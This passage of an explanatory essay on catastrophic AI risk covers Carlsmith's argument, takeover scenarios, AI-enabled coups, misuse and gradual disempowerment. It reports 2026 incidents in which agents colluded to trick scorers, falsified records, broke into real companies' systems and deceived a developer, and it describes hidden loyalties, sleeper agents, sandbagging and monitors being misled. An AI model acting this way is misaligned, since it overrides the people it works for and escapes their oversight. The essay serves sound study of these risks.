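The $1 trillion damage threshold is roughly the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, which could prompt companies and governments to act before losses reach that level. The systems' abilities or goals might also be too limited to cause so much harm. He still put the probability of such damage at 65%, because he had already assumed by this stage of the argument that dangerous systems are tempting to deploy. Many organisations, some of them reckless, would have the opportunity to deploy them, and he is pessimistic about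 international coordination, citing climate change.

Disempowering humanity is a much bigger step. Carlsmith lists what a power-seeking system might use, including hacking, money, extra computing power, persuasion, hired or blackmailed workers, automated factories and weapons. Each has limits. Hacking has to beat the defences in place at the time, which AI may have strengthened. New technology can require laboratories and physical experiments, which take time and are hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual experts may still not outperform large organisations that have their own AI. A misaligned system might also have to compete with other misaligned systems.

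People would probably respond as well. Countries have restricted technologies before, including human cloning and, after well-known accidents, nuclear power. Carlsmith thinks a frightening failure could lead to recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans.

Carlsmith doubts this response for three reasons. If AI research automates itself, there may be little time to learn from one failure before a worse one follows. A safe method may also cost money or reduce a system's abilities, which researchers call an "alignment tax", so careful developers would fall behind careless ones. And if society repairs the damage without solving the technical problem that caused it, the failures can continue. Carlsmith settled on 40% and the superforecasters on 5%, the largest gap between them in relative terms.

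They also disagreed about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. One reason for doubt is that a future run by AI might be good, either because the systems have valuable lives of their own or because intelligent beings tend to converge on the right values. Carlsmith thinks such convergence is unlikely. He argues that if someone programs a machine to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to discover that it ought to win. He is concerned about people losing power without choosing to, but he does not claim that they have a permanent right to rule over AI, and he thinks sharing power might eventually be right.

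### Does multiplying six premises make the risk look too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, calls one form of this error the "multiple stage fallacy". If people hesitate to give any premise a probability above about 90%, a writer can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument for it into enough premises. For example, multiplying ten premises at 90% each gives a probability of about 35%.

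Another bias comes from estimating a premise's probability without assuming that the earlier premises are true. For example, someone might rate disempowerment as unlikely because alignment will probably be easy. But the table already accounts for that possibility two rows earlier, so this estimate should assume that alignment is not easy. Counting the same doubt twice makes the product too small.

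The conclusion could also be true when one of the premises is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith accepts this, and treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He would add a percentage point or two for the cases his premises leave out.

Using fewer premises has the opposite danger, since it can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he already had the longer version's answer in mind.

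The superforecasters' estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but the group's combined estimate for all six together was 1%. The product of a group's typical answers to separate questions can differ from its typical answer for the whole, particularly if the same people give high figures throughout.

Small changes in the inputs affect the result more than any of these corrections. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five figures raises the product from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to about 2%. When he tried his own low and high values, the results ranged from about 1% to 40%. The premises are therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating the probability.

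### One system, many systems, or an alliance

Carlsmith's premises do not specify how many systems take part or how quickly they act. Writers on takeover have described three main versions.

| Version | Speed | Number of systems | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system rises fast | A sudden jump in ability | One | When nobody can stop the system any more, which may be before anyone notices |
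| Many systems fail together | A gradual rise, then a rapid breakdown | Many, possibly with different goals | When failures in a crisis spread faster than people can repair them |
| AIs in powerful positions collude | Fast or slow | Several systems, or many copies of one | When people can no longer remove the AIs from those positions |

Bostrom's book is the best-known source for the first version. In it, a system goes through an intelligence explosion, prepares in secret, and acts openly once resistance is hopeless. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods would lead to this outcome. They say developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. In their illustrative story, an AI called Sable secretly copies itself out of its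 developer's control, gathers money and human helpers, and causes an epidemic that leaves people more dependent on AI. They do not predict those particular steps, but compare the situation to playing a strong chess program, where a person can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

Developers can practise on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a method that works on systems too weak to take over may fail on the first one strong enough, and that nobody gets a second try. Their argument is strongest if abilities jump suddenly. If abilities rise gradually, developers may get many partial failures to learn from, unless misaligned systems all wait until they are strong enough to take over.

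The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the second version in 2019, in the second story of *What Failure Looks Like*. In it, companies and governments gradually hand over manufacturing, logistics and law enforcement to AI systems. Some of those systems have learned to seek influence, and they obey because obedience keeps them running. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack makes a few of them fail. Each failure puts other systems into situations their training did not cover, and they fail too.

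This scenario doesn't require any system to be superintelligent or to agree on a plan with the others. In the earlier calculation, a crisis could raise every system's chance of success from 5% to 20% at once, so systems that had never communicated might all stop cooperating at the same time. Society's dependence on AI therefore matters more here than the ability of any one system. If people kept the skills and equipment to run essential services by hand, they might be able to recover from the disaster.

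In the third version, AI systems hold positions such as running factories, guarding computer networks or supervising other AIs, and they cooperate against people. The researcher Andrew Critch has described a fast form of this, in which several systems become superintelligent within months and each manages much of one industry. In the first year people enjoy free housing and food. By the second year they depend entirely on the machines, whose factories are too well defended for anyone to shut down. The systems agree to divide the Earth among themselves and use up resources that people need to survive, such as drinking water and farmland.

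Collusion matters to safety planning because developers hope to use some AI systems to watch others. Systems with different goals might well report each other. However, copies of one model are likely to have similar goals, and Carlsmith expects they could share information much more effectively than human groups. He also thinks systems with fairly different goals might cooperate against people.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

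In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered real companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the OpenAI case for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The designers of the exercises estimate that 30–40% could not be solved by the permitted method. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and began working together on ways to trick the program that scored their answers. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. About 95% were copies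 of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, writing "However task impossible, peers doing it." Some ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments that might help the others. Moral objections occasionally limited their actions, as when one agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, but rarely stopped the attack. In three to six transcripts, an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

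This is direct evidence about collusion, and critics of the alliance version can no longer assume that separate agents will pursue only their own tasks or report one another. But nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, and OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, so the case does not show whether systems with different goals would do the same.

There is also evidence that a modest goal can lead an agent to seek power. To pass an exercise, agents collected passwords, internet access and administrator rights. They showed no sign of trying to keep these afterwards, and many just tried to finish their task. Carlsmith's later premises require systems that seek power on a much larger scale and keep it.

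The evidence on deception is mixed. At least 20% of the agents examined showed an interest in falsifying their own records, and about 7% managed it in small tests. They said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but OpenAI was not running the check they were trying to defeat. Agents also often tried to get around automatic security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. That is some evidence against a treacherous turn in this case, although the technique for falsifying records would also be useful to a system trying to hide from people.

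The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it misled them. The inquiry stopped at 13 July and did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse.

The events before the attack are a small test of Carlsmith's hope that early failures lead to corrections. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they caused an outage by breaking into an internal system. The company paused some tests, repaired the flaw and deleted the messages. It restarted the exercises on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. The repair had closed one route without changing what the agents tended to do. People could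 still stop these systems, however. The attack died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### The Anthropic incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first scan had missed. A much wider search then found nothing else as severe. In all four cases the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

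Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was targeting was real, but assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a copy of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

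At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the transcript with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had recklessly risked real harm in pursuing their tasks. They found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

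The most important finding for Carlsmith's argument is that Anthropic's tests had not warned it of misalignment this severe, whereas he had expected ordinary tests to reveal many alignment problems before release. One type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's insistence that nothing was real misled the monitor too. These failures strengthen the alignment difficulty premise by showing that a company can find a model attractive to deploy without knowing how it will behave. The support is limited because the models were carrying out hacking exercises with their usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that its newer blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour, and it considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

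The incidents at both companies caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and they have no bearing on whether a world run by AI would be a catastrophe. They offer only indirect evidence about the step from damage to disempowerment. Models can now break into some real organisations without human help, but none of these models tried to make itself impossible to remove.

Anthropic's finding of no concealment covers only its four cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case in August. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real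 software developer to approve malicious code. Deceiving an outsider to finish a task is different from hiding long-term aims from the company that built the model, but it is closer to the behaviour that a treacherous turn requires.

Newer models have done better in simulations of these situations. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic credits changes in training and has some experimental support for this, but it is cautious because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that the company and the institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognise tests. If recognition explains the change, the lower rates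 are poor evidence of how the models would behave on the real internet.

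## How could people use advanced AI to cause mass casualties or seize power?

An AI system that reliably does what its user wants can still cause a catastrophe if the user wants one, so solving misalignment would leave two pathways open. In the first, AI gives the means of mass killing to people who previously lacked them. In the second, it lets a small group take over a country without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers. Restricting access to powerful AI makes the first pathway less dangerous but the second more dangerous, and widening access does the reverse.

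### Motive and ability

Few people have both the desire and the ability to kill on a huge scale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that this has protected the public. Making a biological weapon takes years of training and a lot of discipline, and people who have both tend to have careers they would not want to lose. Exceptions include Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a disease that spreads from person to person, and Amodei thinks neither was able to make or obtain one.

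One way AI could help attackers is novice uplift, which gives people without training an ability that experts already have. Amodei's main worry is a model that guides an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months and helps correct mistakes, much as technical support helps someone with a faulty computer. Novice uplift mainly increases the number of possible attackers.

Expert uplift gives trained people an ability that nobody had before, which mainly increases the harm that the worst attack could do. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a repurposed medical AI system to generate 40,000 potential chemical weapons in a few hours, though only as computer designs. A more extreme example is "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life. Natural enzymes might be unable to break mirror organisms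 down, so in the worst case these organisms could spread unchecked and destroy all other life. Scientists who warned about this in 2024 thought that mirror bacteria might become possible within one to a few decades. Amodei fears that an AI far more capable than the models of early 2026 could shorten that time.

AI could increase the risk of a deliberate pandemic by giving more people the skill to cause one, even if nobody's motives change. Suppose that 10,000 people have the skill and that one person in a million would want to use it. The expected number of people with both the skill and the motive is 0.01. If AI extends the skill to 100 million people, the expected number rises to 100.

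Amodei considers the best objection to his argument to be that people who want to carry out an attack may not do so. Many violent people are too impatient for a project that takes months. A contagious disease might also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not suit the military fantasies that attract many killers. If only one in 50 of the 100 people in the example carried out an attack, there would still be two attackers. Amodei replies that some terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and that a single successful attack would be enough. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the risk over several years is serious.

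### Are materials and hands-on skill the real limits?

An attack with a biological or chemical weapon has roughly five stages, and an attacker has to get through all of them.

| Stage | How AI might help | What could still stop the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Organising a long project | Discovery by the police, or a change of mind |
| Knowledge | Explaining the science and some practical know-how | Safeguards that block dangerous answers |
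| Acquisition | Finding materials and equipment | Checks by suppliers |
| Production | Giving advice when a step fails | Lack of laboratory skill |
| Delivery | Planning a release | Early detection and a fast medical response |

Sceptics argue that AI helps mostly with knowledge, while the real limits are materials and laboratory skill. As a hypothetical example, a novice might have a 90% chance of succeeding at planning, 20% at gaining the knowledge, 50% at acquiring materials, 10% at production and 50% at delivery. The chance of succeeding at all five is 0.45%. If AI raises the knowledge figure to 80%, the overall chance rises only to 1.8%, because most attempts that reach production still fail there. If AI also raises the production figure to 50%, the overall chance reaches 9%. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a model's advice can replace laboratory practice.

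Amodei replies that the objection has kept changing as models improved. In 2023, sceptics said that models added nothing to what people could find through Google. When that was no longer defensible, they said that models offered theory but no help with getting a weapon. By mid-2025, he writes, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. In the example, tripling the total chance would raise it from 0.45% to 1.35%, so most attempts would still fail, but even a small chance of success matters if many people try.

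The reply is more convincing about materials than about laboratory skill. CAIS reports that the cost of making genetic material to order has halved about every 15 months. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and he notes that no federal rule required American suppliers to screen orders. Mandatory screening would close much of that gap whether or not AI improves. Laboratory skill is harder to judge by argument, because a model may explain a procedure perfectly to someone who still cannot carry it out.

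Developers can also block help at the knowledge stage. Since mid-2025, Anthropic has run filters that detect and block dangerous answers about biology. For some models, these filters account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users, and Amodei worries that rivals could remove theirs to save money. If a company publishes a model's weights, users can run it without any filter, so this protection works only while developers keep control of the most dangerous models.

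### Why biology dominates the extinction debate

Unlike a bomb or a poison, a contagious disease spreads from person to person, so it can reach several continents without an army or a large stockpile. Defenders have to detect it, develop treatments and distribute them to huge numbers of people, and much of the damage may happen before they finish. Amodei thinks AI might eventually give defenders the advantage, but he does not expect this soon.

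Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that killing everyone is much harder than killing millions. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, his team found nuclear war and climate change to be unlikely routes to extinction and considered pandemics the greater threat. An attacker would have to reach isolated communities and defeat any protection survivors developed, and very few people want to kill everyone, themselves included.

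Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control would have unlimited time to drive humanity extinct. This answers Vermeer's argument about takeover, but it hardly applies to misuse, because a terrorist who releases a disease does not control the world afterwards, and the survivors can respond. Extinction through misuse would therefore probably require a weapon far worse than any known disease.

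Cyberattacks are usually discussed as a cause of wider breakdown, because essential services depend on computers. Large-scale AI-led attacks have already happened, but Amodei ranks them below biological attacks because they kill far fewer people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin imagines a state-backed group releasing an adaptive virus against another country's financial system. The virus exploits weaknesses that many AI systems share and spreads into healthcare and defence. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services, and recovery is slow because experts have to rebuild the systems. Martin considers breakdowns of this kind quite plausible but rates their severity as only moderate to low, since they have no obvious path to an existential catastrophe.

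### Why coups have needed many people

Seizing power has always required soldiers to obey the new ruler, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for their cooperation if it outperformed top experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could operate robots capable of replacing soldiers.

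In a military coup, officers use force or the threat of force to replace the government. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the courts, legislators and officials that limit their power, usually over several years. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by military or other elites between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies have rarely had military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Executive coups are a greater concern there. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it became authoritarian.

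Coup plotters do not need most of the army. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Davidson said they mainly have to convince the other soldiers that the coup has already succeeded. They might seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them. Soldiers who privately object then stay quiet because each thinks the others have accepted the new rulers. Davidson took this account from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. He applies it to automated armies, arguing that a plotter who secretly controlled 10% of the military's AI systems could take power if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

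Rulers also need cooperation after they take power. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians after dissatisfaction spread through society. If AI could do the work of people who refused to cooperate, strikes and resignations would put much less pressure on a ruler. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

### Three ways AI could replace them

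In the simplest mechanism, institutions openly make their AI systems loyal to a leader. Suppose that during a dangerous dispute with a rival power, a military buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first if the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. A president could defend this as normal because heads of state often formally command the armed forces and existing military AI leaves legal judgement to human operators. Similar systems in the civil service could selectively enforce laws against the leader's opponents, with no human officials to object.

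The second mechanism is a hidden loyalty. An AI system appears to serve the army or government that bought it, but secretly serves someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. If AI systems already did the company's research, the executive could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. Some of those models would eventually design or run military systems, so the executive would not have to tamper with those systems directly. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a signal appears, but Forethought wrote in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover.

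A few people could also gain exclusive access to the strongest AI systems and might use them to hack an army's robots, build weapons in automated factories without human witnesses, or plan a political campaign that dismantles the limits on their power. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and faster AI research would lengthen that head start. Automation could replace most of the employees who now have access to the newest models and might report a plot.

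These mechanisms can reinforce one another. An executive whose AI workforce is openly loyal can use it to create secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best model makes those loyalties harder for outsiders to detect. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately perform badly for everyone except the person it serves, giving that person exclusive access to its full abilities.

### Would such a coup work?

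Militaries have good reasons to be careful with weapons that could be used to overthrow their own government. Forethought expects competition to weaken that caution, because a country that automates slowly may fear losing a war to one that automates quickly. This is plausible in a military crisis, but it assumes that generals will fear losing control of their own forces less than losing a war. A coup would not require complete automation, since past plotters have succeeded with a few battalions.

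Someone who relies on an AI's hidden loyalty to seize power faces obstacles that a head of state who openly demands obedience does not. Davidson points out that someone could keep a copy of the model and discover the loyalty years later with a better test. Employees might also find it in the training records. He adds that a real army would have hundreds of AI systems controlling many kinds of equipment, so one model might be unable to give its master control of them all, especially if military contractors check the designs.

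A plotter also has to trust the AI. Filan argues that a company that can build a secretly loyal system should worry that the system has secret goals of its own. An executive who is 95% confident in the system still accepts a one in 20 chance that the coup hands power to a misaligned AI. Davidson replies that companies may already have accepted a similar risk by deploying the system. But he agrees with Filan that a plotter would want to give the AI more power than an ordinary company would, and sooner. Worries about misalignment could therefore deter some plotters, though not those who wrongly believe they have solved the problem.

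Another objection is that opponents will also have powerful AI. This is a strong argument against exclusive access as a route to power, particularly if new abilities spread quickly between companies. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026) expects the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models to reach competitors and eventually open models. But it also argues that this spread would reduce the number of people needed for a disruptive attack at a critical moment, which could help small groups seize power. Opponents' AI would not stop a president whose own AI controls the army's robots, because opponents could not install theirs on the same machines. Open loyalty to a head of state is therefore the most credible of the three mechanisms, as it needs neither a large technical lead nor a secret that lasts for years.

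AI's political skill is harder to predict. A study surprised Davidson by finding that AI-written comments on an online debating forum were far more persuasive than most people's. He expects strategic planning to improve later, because AI can quickly check whether a program works but may have to wait years to learn whether a political plan worked.

To counter these mechanisms, Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to command enough military AI for a coup, and that governments should buy military AI from several independent suppliers. Auditors should have access to training data and code so they can check AI systems for hidden loyalties. AI systems should also refuse illegal orders, but that rule gives little guidance in a crisis where a president and a court disagree about the law.

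To prevent exclusive access without arming terrorists, Forethought would share AI's strategic and general intellectual skills with the public where possible, and put weapons design and hacking under the supervision of several independent bodies. Biological knowledge is difficult for any policy of sharing, because the number of people with access matters so much. But the two aims are compatible for some group sizes, since a group large enough to stop its members from seizing power could still be far too small to include many terrorists.

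### When would the harm be existential?

Most successful attacks and coups would fall short of an existential catastrophe.

| Harm | Lesser catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Millions die, and the survivors rebuild | Everyone dies, or civilisation never recovers |
| Seizure of power | A group rules one country until it loses control | A regime controls the world permanently and destroys most of humanity's potential |
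| AI-driven war | Many people die, but societies recover | The war causes extinction or an irreversible collapse |

How catastrophic a coup would be depends mainly on how far the regime's power reaches and how long it lasts. Past dictatorships have lost wars, split into factions or weakened when the leader died. Forethought argues that AI could preserve a ruler's goals indefinitely and replace the subordinates who might betray the regime. A large lead in AI might also let one country dominate all the others. *AI-enabled coups*, an online post introducing the report, suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the leading AI country. Going from there to ruling the world would be much harder if several countries had similarly capable systems.

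Davidson ranks coups second only to AI takeover in importance, and above biological terrorism, though he says he has not studied the comparison in depth. He argues that many people want power and some of them will control advanced AI in the normal course of their jobs, whereas few people want a pandemic and powerful institutions have every reason to prevent one. Martin rates lasting global dictatorship as potentially very severe but not very plausible, because totalitarian states are rare and a moderate increase in authoritarianism seems more likely. In one route he describes, governments might introduce intrusive surveillance to stop people from building weapons with AI, and then never remove it.

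People also disagree about whether permanent human rule would be better than permanent AI rule. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and a human takeover only a tenth of it. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human takeover might then be an improvement if it prevented an AI takeover that was more than 10% likely. Someone replied that a person plotting a takeover would have to trust AI with power while most people opposed the plan, which would give a misaligned system an easy opportunity to take over. If the AI instead obeyed the plotter, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. On this view, human takeovers would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over.

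### War

Martin considers war the most serious of the risks he examines, and it could happen without a terrorist or a would-be dictator. He rates its severity as high and its plausibility as moderate, though he says these ratings come from intuition rather than rigorous analysis. AI could raise the stakes of a conflict before anyone uses it as a weapon. If a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others permanently, it may prefer to attack while it still has a chance of winning.

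Automation could also make wars easier to start, because leaders who can send machines instead of soldiers face less opposition at home. CAIS warns of "flash wars", in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that a small incident escalates before people can stop it, much as automated trading contributed to a sudden stock-market crash in 2010. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* describes six ways in which AI in or around nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely.

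People have sometimes stopped such escalation. In 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused to agree. Because the captain's own judgement favoured firing, the case supports keeping several people in charge of such decisions more than it supports relying on human judgement in general.

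Even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, if RAND's assessment is right. The risk of extinction would be greater if AI helped governments to develop new weapons, particularly contagious ones. At least 15 countries had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. Governments already have laboratories and trained staff, so the practical limits that hinder a novice would hinder them much less. The main restraint would be that a disease released in a war could also kill the attacker's own population.

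## How could people lose control gradually, without a takeover?

People could lose control of their future even if no AI system seeks power and nobody plans a coup. Governments, companies and schools would keep running, but people would have less and less say in what those institutions do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need them. People influence institutions deliberately, as voters and customers, but also because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did those jobs better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer need people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that votes and consumer choices would lose much of their influence too.

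### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of national output has gone to paying workers. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and displaced workers moved to others. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave displaced workers few other jobs, and companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that did not. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would increase the need to replace them with AI.

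People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people direct 95% of the spending in an economy and AI systems direct 5%. If human spending grows by 3% a year and AI spending by 20%, then after 40 years people spend more than three times as much, but their share of the total has fallen to 4%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

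Culture has so far depended on people too. A custom or ideology that ruined its community tended to die out with that community, which limited how harmful it could become. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, that limit would no longer apply. *Human empowerment in an AI society* compares such ideas to a virus that has adapted to one species and sometimes infects another. The virus can be arbitrarily deadly to the second species because it does not depend on that species. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example, the volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave the same way.

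In discussing the state, Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources. These governments need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, and using AI for policing and administration, would need even less from them. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. But it still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government could do without them entirely.

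Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may fail to correct one another, because companies can influence the voters and the state that might otherwise restrain them. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same and win rules that make them even richer.

Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should introduce a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also favour such taxes, but warn that people who live on government payments have little economic leverage over the government, while it has a great deal over them.

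### Measurable goals, weakened societies and polycrisis

In the first story of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a society that AI steers towards whatever is easy to measure. People can learn by trial and error which message persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. AI would help much more with the first kind of task than the second, so companies would pursue profit by manipulating customers, and legislators would pass laws that only appeared to solve problems. Investors might try to use their profits to improve the world, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded.

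People would correct these failures at first, but the corrections would eventually become too complicated for them, and they would hand that job to AI systems that also pursued measurable targets. In Christiano's story, people might not react in time because they really would be getting richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed something had gone wrong. His story requires AI systems that pursue poor substitutes for what people want, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account, each system could do exactly what its owner asked.

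Unlike the previous two stories, which could end without a disaster, Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends in one. It starts from harms that people usually discuss as ethical problems rather than as threats to humanity. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, which include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights. Each makes society less able to absorb a shock. For example, a country might recover quickly from a cyberattack on its banks if citizens believe official announcements. After years of fake announcements, the same attack could cause a run on the banks, and then shortages and riots that the government is too weak to stop.

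Kasirzadeh's hypothesis implies that policies against today's AI harms would also reduce existential risk, so it connects two fields whose researchers often ignore each other. The claim that the collapse would be permanent is the hardest part to establish, because people have rebuilt after plagues, wars and the fall of empires.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that AI could plausibly cause several separate harms, that these could interact to be much worse than their sum, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. Suppose unemployment and disinformation would each do 10 units of harm alone. If unemployed people are easier to mislead, and misled voters block help for the unemployed, the two together might do 50 units instead of 20.

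Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools, and that no AI has limitless ambitions. His argument can therefore persuade people who find takeover stories far-fetched. He deliberately leaves out ways AI might reduce these harms, such as by improving computer security. He compares his work to NASA studying how a mission could fail, and claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate.

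### A ministry that hands over its decisions

Imagine a ministry that decides 2,000 disability claims a day. It employs 1,000 caseworkers, who spend about half a day on each claim.

| Year | What AI takes over | Why the ministry agrees | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafting decisions for caseworkers to check | Claimants wait days instead of months | Very little |
| 3 | Deciding claims, with 20 staff approving the results | AI makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers did | Time to examine each case |
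| 5 | Hearing appeals | Appeals are now the slowest stage | A fresh look by a person |
| 7 | Writing the guidance for decisions | AI can find patterns across all the claims | Officials who know the rules without asking AI |
| 9 | Drafting the budget and new laws | Its forecasts have beaten the officials' | An independent estimate for the minister |

From year 3, each of the 20 approvers handles 100 claims a day, which leaves about four minutes per claim. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who get too many approval requests may start approving them by habit, leaving them with only nominal authority. Skills also decline. In the simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people's ability grows when they do a task and shrinks when they delegate it. How much they delegate depends on how far their ability falls short of the AI's and on what their neighbours do, so losing skill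 can lead them to delegate more.

A minister who wanted to reverse all this in year 10 would have to hire and train about 1,000 people while claims piled up. The expense and delays would be immediate, and they would protect against a problem that might never occur. Relying on AI doesn't hurt claimants as long as it decides their claims well. It becomes dangerous when a new government wants different rules and nobody in the ministry can tell whether the system is applying them.

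### Would aligned AI assistants prevent this?

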